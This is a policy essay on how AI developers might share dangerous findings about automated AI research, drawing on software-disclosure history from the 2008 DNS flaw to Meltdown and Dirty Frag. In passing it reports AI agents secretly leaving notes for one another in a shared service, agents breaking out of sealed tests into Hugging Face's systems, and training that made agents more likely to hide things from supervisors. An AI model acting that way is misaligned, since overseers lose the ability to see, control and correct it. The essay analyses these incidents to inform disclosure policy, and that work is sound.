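Vendors had reasonable objections to a sudden cut in the deadline. They told Project Zero that it would expose users to unfixed flaws, that they might have to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, and that some companies would give up on meeting the deadline. In response, Project Zero phased in the change over 14 months. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not displace a process that depends on people and trust. But an embargo can't give a vendor more time if attackers are going to find the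 flaw anyway.

### Would 90 days suit findings about automated research?

Suppose frontier developers adopted Project Zero's old 90-day limit for dangerous findings. A developer that made such a finding would immediately tell the rivals able to act on it. After 90 days, it would tell everyone else, including smaller developers, outside researchers and any government or evaluator not already told.

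However, the AI system in the report might be out of date by the time they read it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. They gave each model eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming every time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a type of AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

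The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

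If both trends continued, the leading models would improve by the following amounts during an embargo:

| Length of embargo | Growth in efficiency at choosing experiments | Growth in quality of final results |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 1% |
| 30 days | 26% | 5% |
| 45 days | 41% | 7% |
| 90 days | 98% | 15% |

On the first measure, a model would be about twice as efficient by the end of a 90-day embargo, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 3.3 times because the doubling time is uncertain. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, a little worse than the best experts, and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. At the measured rate, that much progress takes about four and a half months. A report that "our agents still choose experiments slightly less well than our best staff" could therefore be wrong soon after it became public, and readers might be reassured when they should be starting to worry.

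The second measure gives a much less dramatic answer, and it's not obvious which measure to use. Efficiency matters more for the pace of research, because companies have limited computing power for experiments. But the final score is more relevant to whether AI can produce a result that people couldn't, and 90 days makes little difference to that score.

TasteVal's tasks are also smaller and easier to score than real research, and models don't have to choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. An older model's fell by a similar proportion, so messier work may lower the multiplier without slowing its growth from one model to the next. None of the 540 model submissions they examined contained a new method, so progress could slow if further gains need original ideas.

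OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks provide a rough check from real work. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. At that pace, it would rise by about a third in 90 days, which is slower than TasteVal's main trend but still fast enough to make an old figure misleading.

Some findings stay useful for longer than performance figures. The discovery that separate agents will leave notes for one another in a shared service, for example, is still useful when the model involved is no longer in use. Yet a long embargo could have done harm there too. If OpenAI had understood the message board when a team first noticed it, on about 26 May, and started a 90-day embargo that day, people outside the group would not have learned of it until 24 August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Even CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 10 July, the day before agents broke into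 Hugging Face's systems, while a 30-day embargo would have ended on 25 June.

It's also unclear what AI developers would do with the 90 days. A software vendor needs the time to write a patch, but many findings about AI have no patch. Often the useful response is for developers to check their own systems, which can be quick. Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting to search its records. Developers might need several weeks to repair a safeguard that criminals could otherwise learn to bypass, so the new 30-day limits in software look about right for those cases. For an incident that other companies could be repeating now, the seven-day rule for flaws under attack is a better model.

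An attacker can't use a measurement of how fast research is accelerating to find a target, so the usual security reason for an embargo mostly doesn't apply. If a developer delays publishing the measurement for commercial reasons, it should at least include the date it was taken and the recent rate of growth, so readers can estimate the current value.

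## What goes wrong when many competitors hold the same secret?

A flaw in one company's product is usually a secret between that company and whoever found it. But a flaw in a shared standard or component can affect dozens of competing vendors, and each has to keep quiet until the others have a fix ready. AI developers would be in the same position if one of them privately warned the rest about a failure that all their systems might share.

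### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky accidentally found a way to break the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. When a name server needs an address, it sends a query and accepts the first reply with the right identification number, one of 65,536 possibilities. An attacker could send forged replies and hope to guess the number, but the genuine reply would normally arrive before a correct guess. The server would then store the address, perhaps for a day, and send no more queries for it during that time.

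Kaminsky requested names that didn't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. Each request gave him a new set of guesses, and one correct guess was enough to redirect traffic meant for Google. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

The fault lay in the design of DNS, so most companies that made DNS software had to fix it. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* reports that 16 experts and vendors met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle on 31 March, many without knowing why they had come. Paul Vixie, whose nonprofit maintained the most widely used DNS program, had picked them. In *The list of 16*, Vixie (2008) explained that he had chosen the software makers and network operators that needed the most time to protect their customers, plus a few experts who could help design a fix.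 He thought inviting another 50 people with useful expertise would have "almost guaranteed a leak".

CERT/CC, the American coordinator, then approached more vendors in two rounds, as Faber described in *Responsible Disclosure* (2008). In the first, it gave no details and only asked which vendors wrote their own DNS software. In the second, it sent the technical description and the schedule. CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors in all, and on 8 July the vendors released their patches together. Attackers often study a patch to learn what it repairs, so a vendor that released one early would have exposed everyone else's customers. The group had also deliberately chosen a fix that disguised the flaw.

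Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days, until he could explain it at a conference in August, but they held off for only 13. Some well-known researchers doubted that the flaw was serious, and network administrators complained that they couldn't judge whether the patch was worth the disruption. Kaminsky therefore briefed two of the doubters by phone, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security.

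On 21 July Halvar Flake, a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a guess at the flaw. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked* (natron, 2008), a message posted that day, described the guess as close but incomplete. A few hours later Matasano published the full explanation. It removed the post and apologised, as TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs* reported, but copies had already spread. Attack code was available by 23 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. A quarter of the servers in one group that Faber tracked were still vulnerable a month after the patch.

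Bruce Schneier concluded at the time that too many people had known about the flaw for it to stay secret (Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*). But the vendors had kept it secret for the 14 weeks they needed. The leak came from a company that had no DNS product to fix and had learned the details only because Kaminsky needed to win over his critics. Faber judged that the long private period added "minimal risk", though this is a coordinator's assessment of its own work. Schneier was also sure that attackers had heard the details before the public did, but he gave no evidence.

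### Fixes that give the secret away

People who know a secret usually have to act on it, and others can see what they do. Although the patch for the DNS flaw was disguised, the first outsider to work out the flaw needed only about two days, according to *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008).

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, discovered how to read traffic protected by WPA2, the standard that secures most Wi-Fi networks. He called the attack KRACK. In mid-July he told the vendors whose products he had tested, and he planned to publish in August (Bekker, 2017). He then realised that the problem was in the standard itself and brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October.

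This annoyed OpenBSD, a free operating system project that had been among the first to hear. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, had already complained that programmers find it discouraging to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. Vanhoef let the project release its patch without saying what it was for. He later called this a bad decision in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, because somebody could have rediscovered the flaw by reading the patch. He added that OpenBSD would receive future warnings closer to the end of an embargo.

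OpenBSD may not have broken any promise. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that the patch came out on 30 August, the deadline Vanhoef had first proposed. The deadline was then extended by about seven weeks because so many more vendors needed time. The vulnerability stayed secret until October anyway, but anyone who understood OpenBSD's patch could have attacked other vendors' customers in the meantime.

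In May 2026, a public patch ended an embargo. Hyunwoo Kim had found Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. On 29 and 30 April, Kim reported them privately to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that Kim also submitted patches to a publicly readable mailing list for kernel networking developers.

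On 7 May Kim sent the details to linux-distros, a private mailing list where the organisations that package Linux for users prepare their fixes. The embargo was supposed to last until 12 May, but the details were public about four hours after Kim's message. A developer named Trevor, who was studying a related flaw, had noticed the patches and published an attack. He told iTnews that he had broken the embargo by accident (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). "Anyone can read code commits," he said in Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*.

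AI developers mostly work on private code, so a rival can't read their patches. But a company warned about escaping agents might stop a training run, disconnect a tool or ask a contractor to recheck its test machines. If three companies did this in the same week, some of their employees and contractors would probably guess that something was wrong, and roughly what. A warning that research is accelerating calls for less immediate action, so it would leave fewer clues.

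### Members who pass the secret on

Since 2008 Microsoft has given competing security companies early details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Early notice lets all of them update their own products in time to block attacks.

Microsoft has confirmed one deliberate breach. According to Cyber Security News, in 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement by leaking code that exploited a Windows flaw.

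A much more damaging leak is suspected, but not confirmed, in a 2025 case involving SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In May a researcher demonstrated a SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's own analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but it fixed only part of the problem, and an emergency update followed on 20 July (Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025)). Attackers got into more than 400 systems, including some at the US Department of Energy.

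Childs thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the early information to build the attack. The timing fits, and the first attacks came before the patch, so the attackers can't have learned of the flaw from it. However, anyone who followed the contest had known since May that SharePoint had a serious flaw. Another team could have found it independently, or a spy could have stolen the details from Microsoft. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but declined to name any member.

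In July, Microsoft nonetheless restricted members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members used to get working attack code in advance. They now get "a more general written description", and only when the patch comes out, as Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports. About a dozen Chinese companies belong to the programme, and their customers will presumably wait longer for protection, whether or not any of those companies leaked.

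The new rule makes sense even if nobody broke a promise in 2025. A company that must report flaws to its government can't keep them secret from it, whatever the company has agreed with Microsoft. Developers in different countries would need to ask one another about such duties before sharing a dangerous finding.

### Who hears first

Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. Google found it by 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL's maintainers on 1 April. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 3 April, according to a newspaper investigation that bennyboy64 summarised in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*.

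Normally the affected vendors would have prepared patches together on a closed mailing list, but they didn't for Heartbleed, as eWeek explained. Google and the web-security company CloudFlare protected their own systems before the announcement. Facebook and Akamai also had early notice, while Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter and Cisco did not, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux, heard late on 6 April through its contacts at OpenSSL. It emailed other Linux makers, and a few that answered quickly got the details some hours before the public. Ubuntu tried to get them but was too late.

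OpenSSL published on 7 April. It had apparently planned to wait until 9 April, but because there had been two independent discoveries, it had to assume that attackers might know too.

The warning could spread unevenly without deliberate favouritism, because people with the secret told people they knew, and some companies had better connections than others. CloudFlare and Akamai compete with Amazon to deliver websites' content, so the uneven warning gave those two companies a commercial advantage as well as a security one.

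Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors from Intel and other makers that let a program read memory it shouldn't have access to. Several large companies had months to decide whom to tell about them, but the outcome was still uneven. Google told the chipmakers in June 2017 and gave them its usual 90 days, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. It later extended the deadline twice (Digital Trends), eventually to 9 January 2018. The story leaked, and the companies had to publish on 3 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

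By then Intel had warned a small number of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to a press report that techyes reproduced. Microsoft had given several antivirus makers a few weeks' notice because its fix could conflict with their products (Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*). But Reuters (2018) reported that Intel did not tell US-CERT, the American government's cyber-emergency team, until the news was public. Many smaller companies got no warning either.

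Intel defended its silence by saying that no hacker was known to have used the flaws and that they didn't seem to threaten industrial control systems. Google had left the chipmakers to decide whether to inform governments. One can reasonably argue for telling as few people as possible when nobody is under attack. But telling Lenovo and Alibaba and not US-CERT is harder to defend, because the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws before the US government did.

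The leaders of two congressional committees also objected that some companies have to test a patch extensively before installing it, so without timely notice these companies stay exposed for longer (Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*).

Some frontier AI developers buy computing power or take investment from companies that train competing models, and many researchers at different developers used to work together. If developers shared warnings privately through those relationships, some competitors would hear quickly and others wouldn't hear at all.

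### How likely is a leak?

The famous cases suggest that embargoes usually end early:

| Secret | First private report | Planned publication | Details became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw | by 19 March 2008 | early August 2008 | 21 July 2008 |
| Heartbleed | 1 April 2014 | 9 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 |
| KRACK | mid-July 2017 | August, then 16 October 2017 | 16 October 2017 |
| Meltdown and Spectre | June 2017 | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 |
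| Dirty Frag | 29 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 |

Cases like Meltdown are famous partly because something went wrong, so the log of the linux-distros list gives a fairer sample. Openwall (2026), the project that runs the list, recorded 139 reports between January and October. At least five (about 4%) became public before the date first proposed. But the list's embargoes were much shorter, with a median of 6.7 days, and most of the flaws were less interesting to outsiders than Meltdown.

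A secret is much more likely to leak during a long embargo than a short one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60 people know a secret, perhaps ten at each of six AI developers, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given week. The chance that all 60 stay quiet for 13 weeks is 0.999 to the power of 780 (60 people × 13 weeks), or about 46%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 54%. If the embargo lasts two weeks, the chance of a leak is about 11%.

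| People who know | 1 week | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6% | 11% | 54% |
| 150 | 14% | 26% | 86% |

Only the number of people multiplied by the number of weeks matters here, so halving either one helps equally.

We can test Vixie's remark about the DNS meeting in the same way. If "almost guaranteed" means a 95% chance of a leak with 66 people, then the chance of a leak with his original 16 would have been about 52% over the same period. Yet the details stayed secret until the patch, even after CERT/CC had sent them to many more companies. Vixie was probably too pessimistic, at least about vendors whose own customers would suffer from a leak.

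The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, that everyone's chance is the same every week, and that the secret can get out only through someone who was told. Real cases break these assumptions in several ways:

- People may share a weak point. If the only danger were a break-in to a mailing list that all 60 used, then everyone's copy would leak at once or not at all. The chance over 13 weeks would be 1.3%, the same as for one person.
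- Some members are much riskier than others. One developer with a legal duty to tell its government could matter more than everyone at the other five put together.
- The risk changes over time. It rises as companies bring in more staff to prepare a fix, and it can jump when an outsider guesses part of the answer. Matasano's post came only hours after Flake's.
- Outsiders can find the same thing. This risk grows with the length of the embargo but not with the number of people told.

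AI has made independent discovery a bigger part of the problem. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. In reply, Lang (2026), of Red Hat, described AI-assisted researchers reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. According to Coopersmith (2026), other maintainers facing a flood of reports seemed to agree with Stanley by May. Shortening the embargo reduces this risk, but choosing more trustworthy members does not.

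### Rules for sharing a secret

Most early guidance on disclosure assumed one discoverer and one vendor, as PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms* notes. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle security emergencies, wrote guidance for larger groups. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) rests on six principles, which HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* lists. Each would have helped in at least one of these cases:

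- Set up relationships and procedures before they are needed. With Heartbleed, Red Hat had to gather a group by email in the last few hours.
- Communicate clearly and consistently. OpenBSD and the vendors that joined later were working to different dates.
- Build and maintain trust. Microsoft had to decide how far to keep trusting members it couldn't clear.
- Minimise the time that anyone is exposed. The DNS vendors did this by releasing their patches on the same day.
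- Respond quickly if the secret gets out early. The first statements about Meltdown and Spectre from Intel and AMD confused people.
- Use a coordinator when appropriate. Vanhoef could write to the vendors he had tested, but CERT/CC could reach far more.

These principles are sensible but hard to enforce, and they don't settle difficult questions such as when to tell a government. FIRST had also circulated a draft of its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016) before the KRACK and Meltdown embargoes began, so written advice was evidently not enough.

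Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out much firmer rules for the linux-distros list. Embargoes may last no more than 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Members may tell only those colleagues who need to work on the fix, and may not hint at the flaw to anyone else. They may not ship an unexplained fix early, which rules out the compromise Vanhoef made with OpenBSD. A member that leaks must immediately tell the reporter and the list, then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak. When the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for organisations outside the list to fix the problem.

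The list also has rules against favouritism. A new member must have spent at least a year fixing security flaws within ten days of their becoming public, and must have users outside its own organisation. Someone already on the private list, or an established and independent member of the public list, must vouch for it. The members discuss each application in public, so a rejected applicant at least knows who decided and why.

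Members don't always keep to the time limit. Nine of the 139 embargoes in 2026 ran at least three days over, though in two of those cases the flaw had already become public elsewhere. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days. The sender of that report had asked for 90 days, and the public message that ended the embargo called the report "AI slop".

Before sending anything to the list, a reporter is supposed to consider what its members could do before the embargo ends. AI developers could use the same test to limit who is told early. For example, if a developer discovered that one contractor's test machines had internet access by mistake, only that contractor and its other clients would need to know immediately. A developer that had never used the contractor could wait for the public account.

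Fourteen days is realistic for the linux-distros list partly because much of the work happens before a flaw reaches it. Someone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel has to tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix before telling the list. Similarly, 16 people designed the DNS solution before CERT/CC briefed the other vendors. A developer with a dangerous finding could also confirm it and work out a response with a handful of people, then tell its rivals shortly before publishing. In the invented example, if six people knew for the first 11 weeks and all 60 for only the last two, the chance of a leak would fall from 54% to about 17%.

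## What can be disclosed without teaching rivals how to automate research?

AI developers were borrowing ideas from software disclosure years before their agents broke into any computer systems. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of two master's students who rebuilt the model objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, whereas software researchers often wait about one month.

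*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns that lessons from disclosing software flaws might not apply to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches most users easily. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. If a finding about AI has no such remedy, publishing it could mainly help people who would misuse it.

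### Where the comparison with software holds

Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody owns the flaw, a patch can remove it, other people can reproduce it, and there are users to protect. The contractor Irregular had mistakenly connected test machines to the internet, and this fault met all four conditions. Irregular ran the machines and could disconnect them. Any client could confirm the fault by trying to reach an outside website, and fixing it protected the organisations that agents might otherwise have attacked. A developer could tell its competitors everything about this fault, because none of the details would help them train a better model.

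Suppose instead that a developer discovers a training method that makes its agents much better at research but also more likely to hide things from their supervisors. This is plausible, since OpenAI blames its agents' unauthorised communication on training that was presumably meant to make them more productive.

No single company owns a training method the way Apple owns macOS. Several rivals may have arrived at the same method, and a developer that finds a danger in it won't know which ones. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with flaws that affect many companies' models at once, where the finder has to report to each company separately. The paper surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

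There may be no patch either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that fixing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. For a dangerous finding about automated AI research, the only complete fix might be to give up the method and the speed it brings. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's other examples is a closer match than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to install locks that had no master key, which meant giving up the feature the owners wanted.

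Reproducing the problem is also harder. Everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes, so one bad result proves little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Rare misbehaviour is especially difficult to confirm. Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a rival that checked 10,000 similar runs would have about an 81% chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that its own agents were safe.

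Finally, a software customer can install a patch or stop using the product, but most of the people a badly supervised research agent might harm aren't customers and can't do either. Only the company running the agent can act, perhaps by slowing its research, which would help its competitors.

Someone who finds a software vulnerability tries to warn defenders before attackers learn about it. With AI research, a rival developer could be both, since it needs the warning to check its own agents but could also use the method to speed up its research.

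### When the news itself is the hazard

A developer can keep its method secret and still speed up its rivals by revealing that the method worked. Suppose that building an agent that designs experiments would cost a company $50 million, and that a working agent would be worth $150 million. The company puts the chance of success at 20%, so the expected value is $30 million, less than the cost, and it doesn't try. Then a competitor announces that its own agent works. If the company now puts the chance at 80%, the expected value rises to $120 million and it builds the agent.

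OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, may be a real example. According to OpenAI's account, which appears in a post by Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Partly because of the rumours, it set its agents to work on all the open problems, and they resolved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. Willison estimated that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

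However, the rumours may not have been the main cause. OpenAI also had a much stronger internal model to try out. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians whose work had started the rumours, asked whether his team's use of OpenAI's coding tool had helped to train that model. OpenAI says it didn't see the team's work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models. A proof is also easier to check than a new way of doing research, so agents can probably search for a proof with less help.

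Rivals may make the same discovery without hearing even a rumour of it. In July two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography about three hours apart. Both had started from the same talk and used the same AI model, according to *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an article from the University of California, Santa Barbara. If frontier developers have similar tools and read the same research, keeping quiet may not gain them much time. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and to set aside the argument that they may as well announce everything because somebody else soon will.

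News of a competitor's progress matters most when it is surprising. Frontier developers already expect AI to take over more of their work, so hearing that a competitor's agents write most of its code wouldn't change many plans, but hearing that the agents reliably choose good research directions might change more of them.

Disclosure could also make a company that is behind less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simulated AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing. Participants in an experiment risk much less than a company does, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern. It suggests that a company might see a rival moving computing power into internal research and feel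 compelled to follow.

Two economic models give reasons to share more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a period of very fast AI progress. The period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much they put into research. The labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down. Each is more tempted to cheat the longer its rivals take to see its internal progress.

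But Gan's labs slow down because publication removes the leader's advantage. A company that announces a breakthrough but keeps the method secret keeps its lead and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. That could easily be worse than publishing the method in full or saying nothing.

### Five layers of a finding

A developer can often avoid this problem by sharing only part of what it knows. Most findings have five layers, which OpenAI's discovery of the agents' message board illustrates:

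- **That a problem exists.** Agents in separate tests were leaving notes for one another in a shared service.
- **How to check for it.** Search shared services for anything that agents have written there.
- **How to reduce it.** Give each agent its own copy of the service, and an acceptable way to abandon a task it can't solve.
- **What caused it.** OpenAI had trained agents to work together, and some of the test's tasks seemed impossible.
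- **How to reproduce it.** Another company would need the training tasks, the scoring method and the test environment.

A rival that knew about the problem, the check and the remedy could protect itself without learning how OpenAI trains its models. Disclosing the cause reveals a little, because it suggests that training agents together is worth doing. OpenAI still published the cause in general terms, which was reasonable because the idea of agents working in teams was already well known. But the details needed to reproduce the behaviour could also help a rival build better teams of agents.

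The later layers aren't always more dangerous. When the finding is that a filter against criminal misuse has failed, the check can itself be the attack, because the message that proves the failure also gets past the filter. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a specific weakness, but a description of its monitors and filters might show someone how to avoid them.

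For the five kinds of finding, these would be reasonable defaults:

| Finding | Tell other developers | Normally stop before |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | the problem, the check, the remedy and the general cause | the transcripts and settings needed to reproduce it |
| Warning sign of acceleration | the growth rate, its date and how the company measured it | what caused the growth |
| Result showing that AI can do a research task | the broad type of task and the extra oversight it needs | the exact task, the test and what made the system succeed |
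| Safeguard failure | the problem, the remedy and any check that doesn't reveal a way past the safeguard | a working bypass, except for those who have to fix it |
| Method that produced a speed-up | any harmful side effect, and how to check for it and reduce it | the method |

The public can usually have the same information as rivals, after a short delay if attackers could use it. An independent evaluator or a government office may need more detail, for example to see what caused an acceleration and judge whether it will continue, but would rarely need the complete method.

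Warning signs seem to be the easiest findings to share, but some measurements reveal much more than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and rates how sensitive each would be. It rates staff productivity surveys as low, because the answers are subjective and of limited use to a competitor. It rates the share of research spending that goes to computing power as moderate, and a breakdown of how a company uses its computing power as high, because the breakdown shows the company's resources and research productivity.

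For the more sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to government, perhaps with industry-wide totals or averages. But when there are only a few companies, an average can reveal how a company's rivals are doing. If three developers report an average speed-up of 1.6, a developer whose own figure is 1.2 can work out that the other two average 1.8, and that it is behind.

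When a developer finds that AI can do a research task, giving rivals the test so they can check the result may also help them automate the task. For example, a rival could train its agents on a good test of whether an agent can choose experiments. The developer could instead let an evaluator keep the test and run it on each company's models. Rivals would then learn which of their own agents needed closer supervision without receiving the test.

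The hardest case is a method that makes a model better at both research and deception. Its developer could describe the deception and publish a test for it that works on any model, regardless of how it was trained. If the test is good, that is enough. But if the deception appears only under conditions that the method creates, a rival needs to know something about the cause to know where to look. The developer must then either reveal part of what gives it an advantage or find a third party that both companies trust to compare their methods privately.

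### Can a rival use a warning without the details?

A developer that withholds too much may send warnings that nobody can use. OpenAI's first announcement in July led John Schulman to suspect the wrong problem, and network administrators were unsure whether to install the DNS patch because it came without an explanation.

Yet the same July announcement was enough for Anthropic, which could work out for itself what to look for once it knew that another company's agents had reached the internet from a sealed test. A brief warning can therefore work well if the check is obvious, but not if even the discoverer had trouble seeing the problem, as OpenAI did with the trends in its training.

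Chan and colleagues set out what a company should record when an AI system tries to subvert its research:

- what the system attempted, and when;
- the task, the model and how much autonomy it had;
- how the company detected the attempt;
- how much damage it did or could have done;
- why it happened, including whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

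A rival could use nearly all of this record, particularly if the developer added how many runs it had checked, but very little of it would help the rival automate research. Such records were rated moderately to highly sensitive for other reasons, because they could reduce confidence in the company's products and reveal specific vulnerabilities. A developer that cuts such a record to one sentence may therefore be protecting its reputation more than its methods.

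Settling some disputes will require more evidence than a developer wants to give a competitor. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company could reject a valid report by insisting that its system is performing within normal limits, a claim outsiders can't check. They propose an independent panel to settle such disagreements. A panel could also examine evidence that one developer won't show another, though its members would need to understand frontier training and work for neither company.

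Leaving out details also gives less protection than it used to, as Anil Madhavapeddy found when he gave an AI agent a rough hint about a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publication most helps people who can apply a discovery but could not make it themselves. Capable agents let more people apply what they read, and they let a well-funded rival rediscover a method from very little information. A short warning that is too vague to help a small company's safety team could still give a large competitor's researchers enough to rediscover the method.

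### What earlier proposals would share

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, June 2024) adapts the process for disclosing software flaws to AI abilities that can serve both attack and defence, such as the ability to find those flaws. It draws on interviews with 66 experts. Under its plan, whoever discovers such an ability tells a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator checks the report and passes it to "defenders", who include government agencies, AI companies and businesses such as DNA-synthesis firms. Everyone else is told later, so that the defenders have as much time as possible to respond.

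In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. Government agencies use the model to find and repair the weak points. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

This plan makes good sense when defenders have something to repair. It helps less with an AI system that acts on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found that no US agency was clearly responsible for that risk, and they thought the system's developer might be best placed to respond, by containing the system or shutting it down. The plan also treats other AI companies as defenders and does not address the possibility that news of a capability would make them race to match it.

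*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues followed it with FLARE-AI, a reporting form developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The form accepts any kind of flaw, including one that has not yet caused harm. The person reporting states whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and can then send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases at once.

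The FLARE-AI reporting form would help when nobody knows which companies have the same flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel of their own for such reports, and that only 18% explicitly covered AI security in their disclosure policies. But Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI mainly for people who find flaws in systems already in use. A developer worried about its own unreleased research agents would have to decide for itself how much to put in the form.

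Charnock and colleagues come closest to addressing automated research. They propose that developers report on the models they use internally for AI research and other sensitive work, every 90 days or whenever that use changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what the developer uses them for, what safeguards it has, and who is in charge of them.

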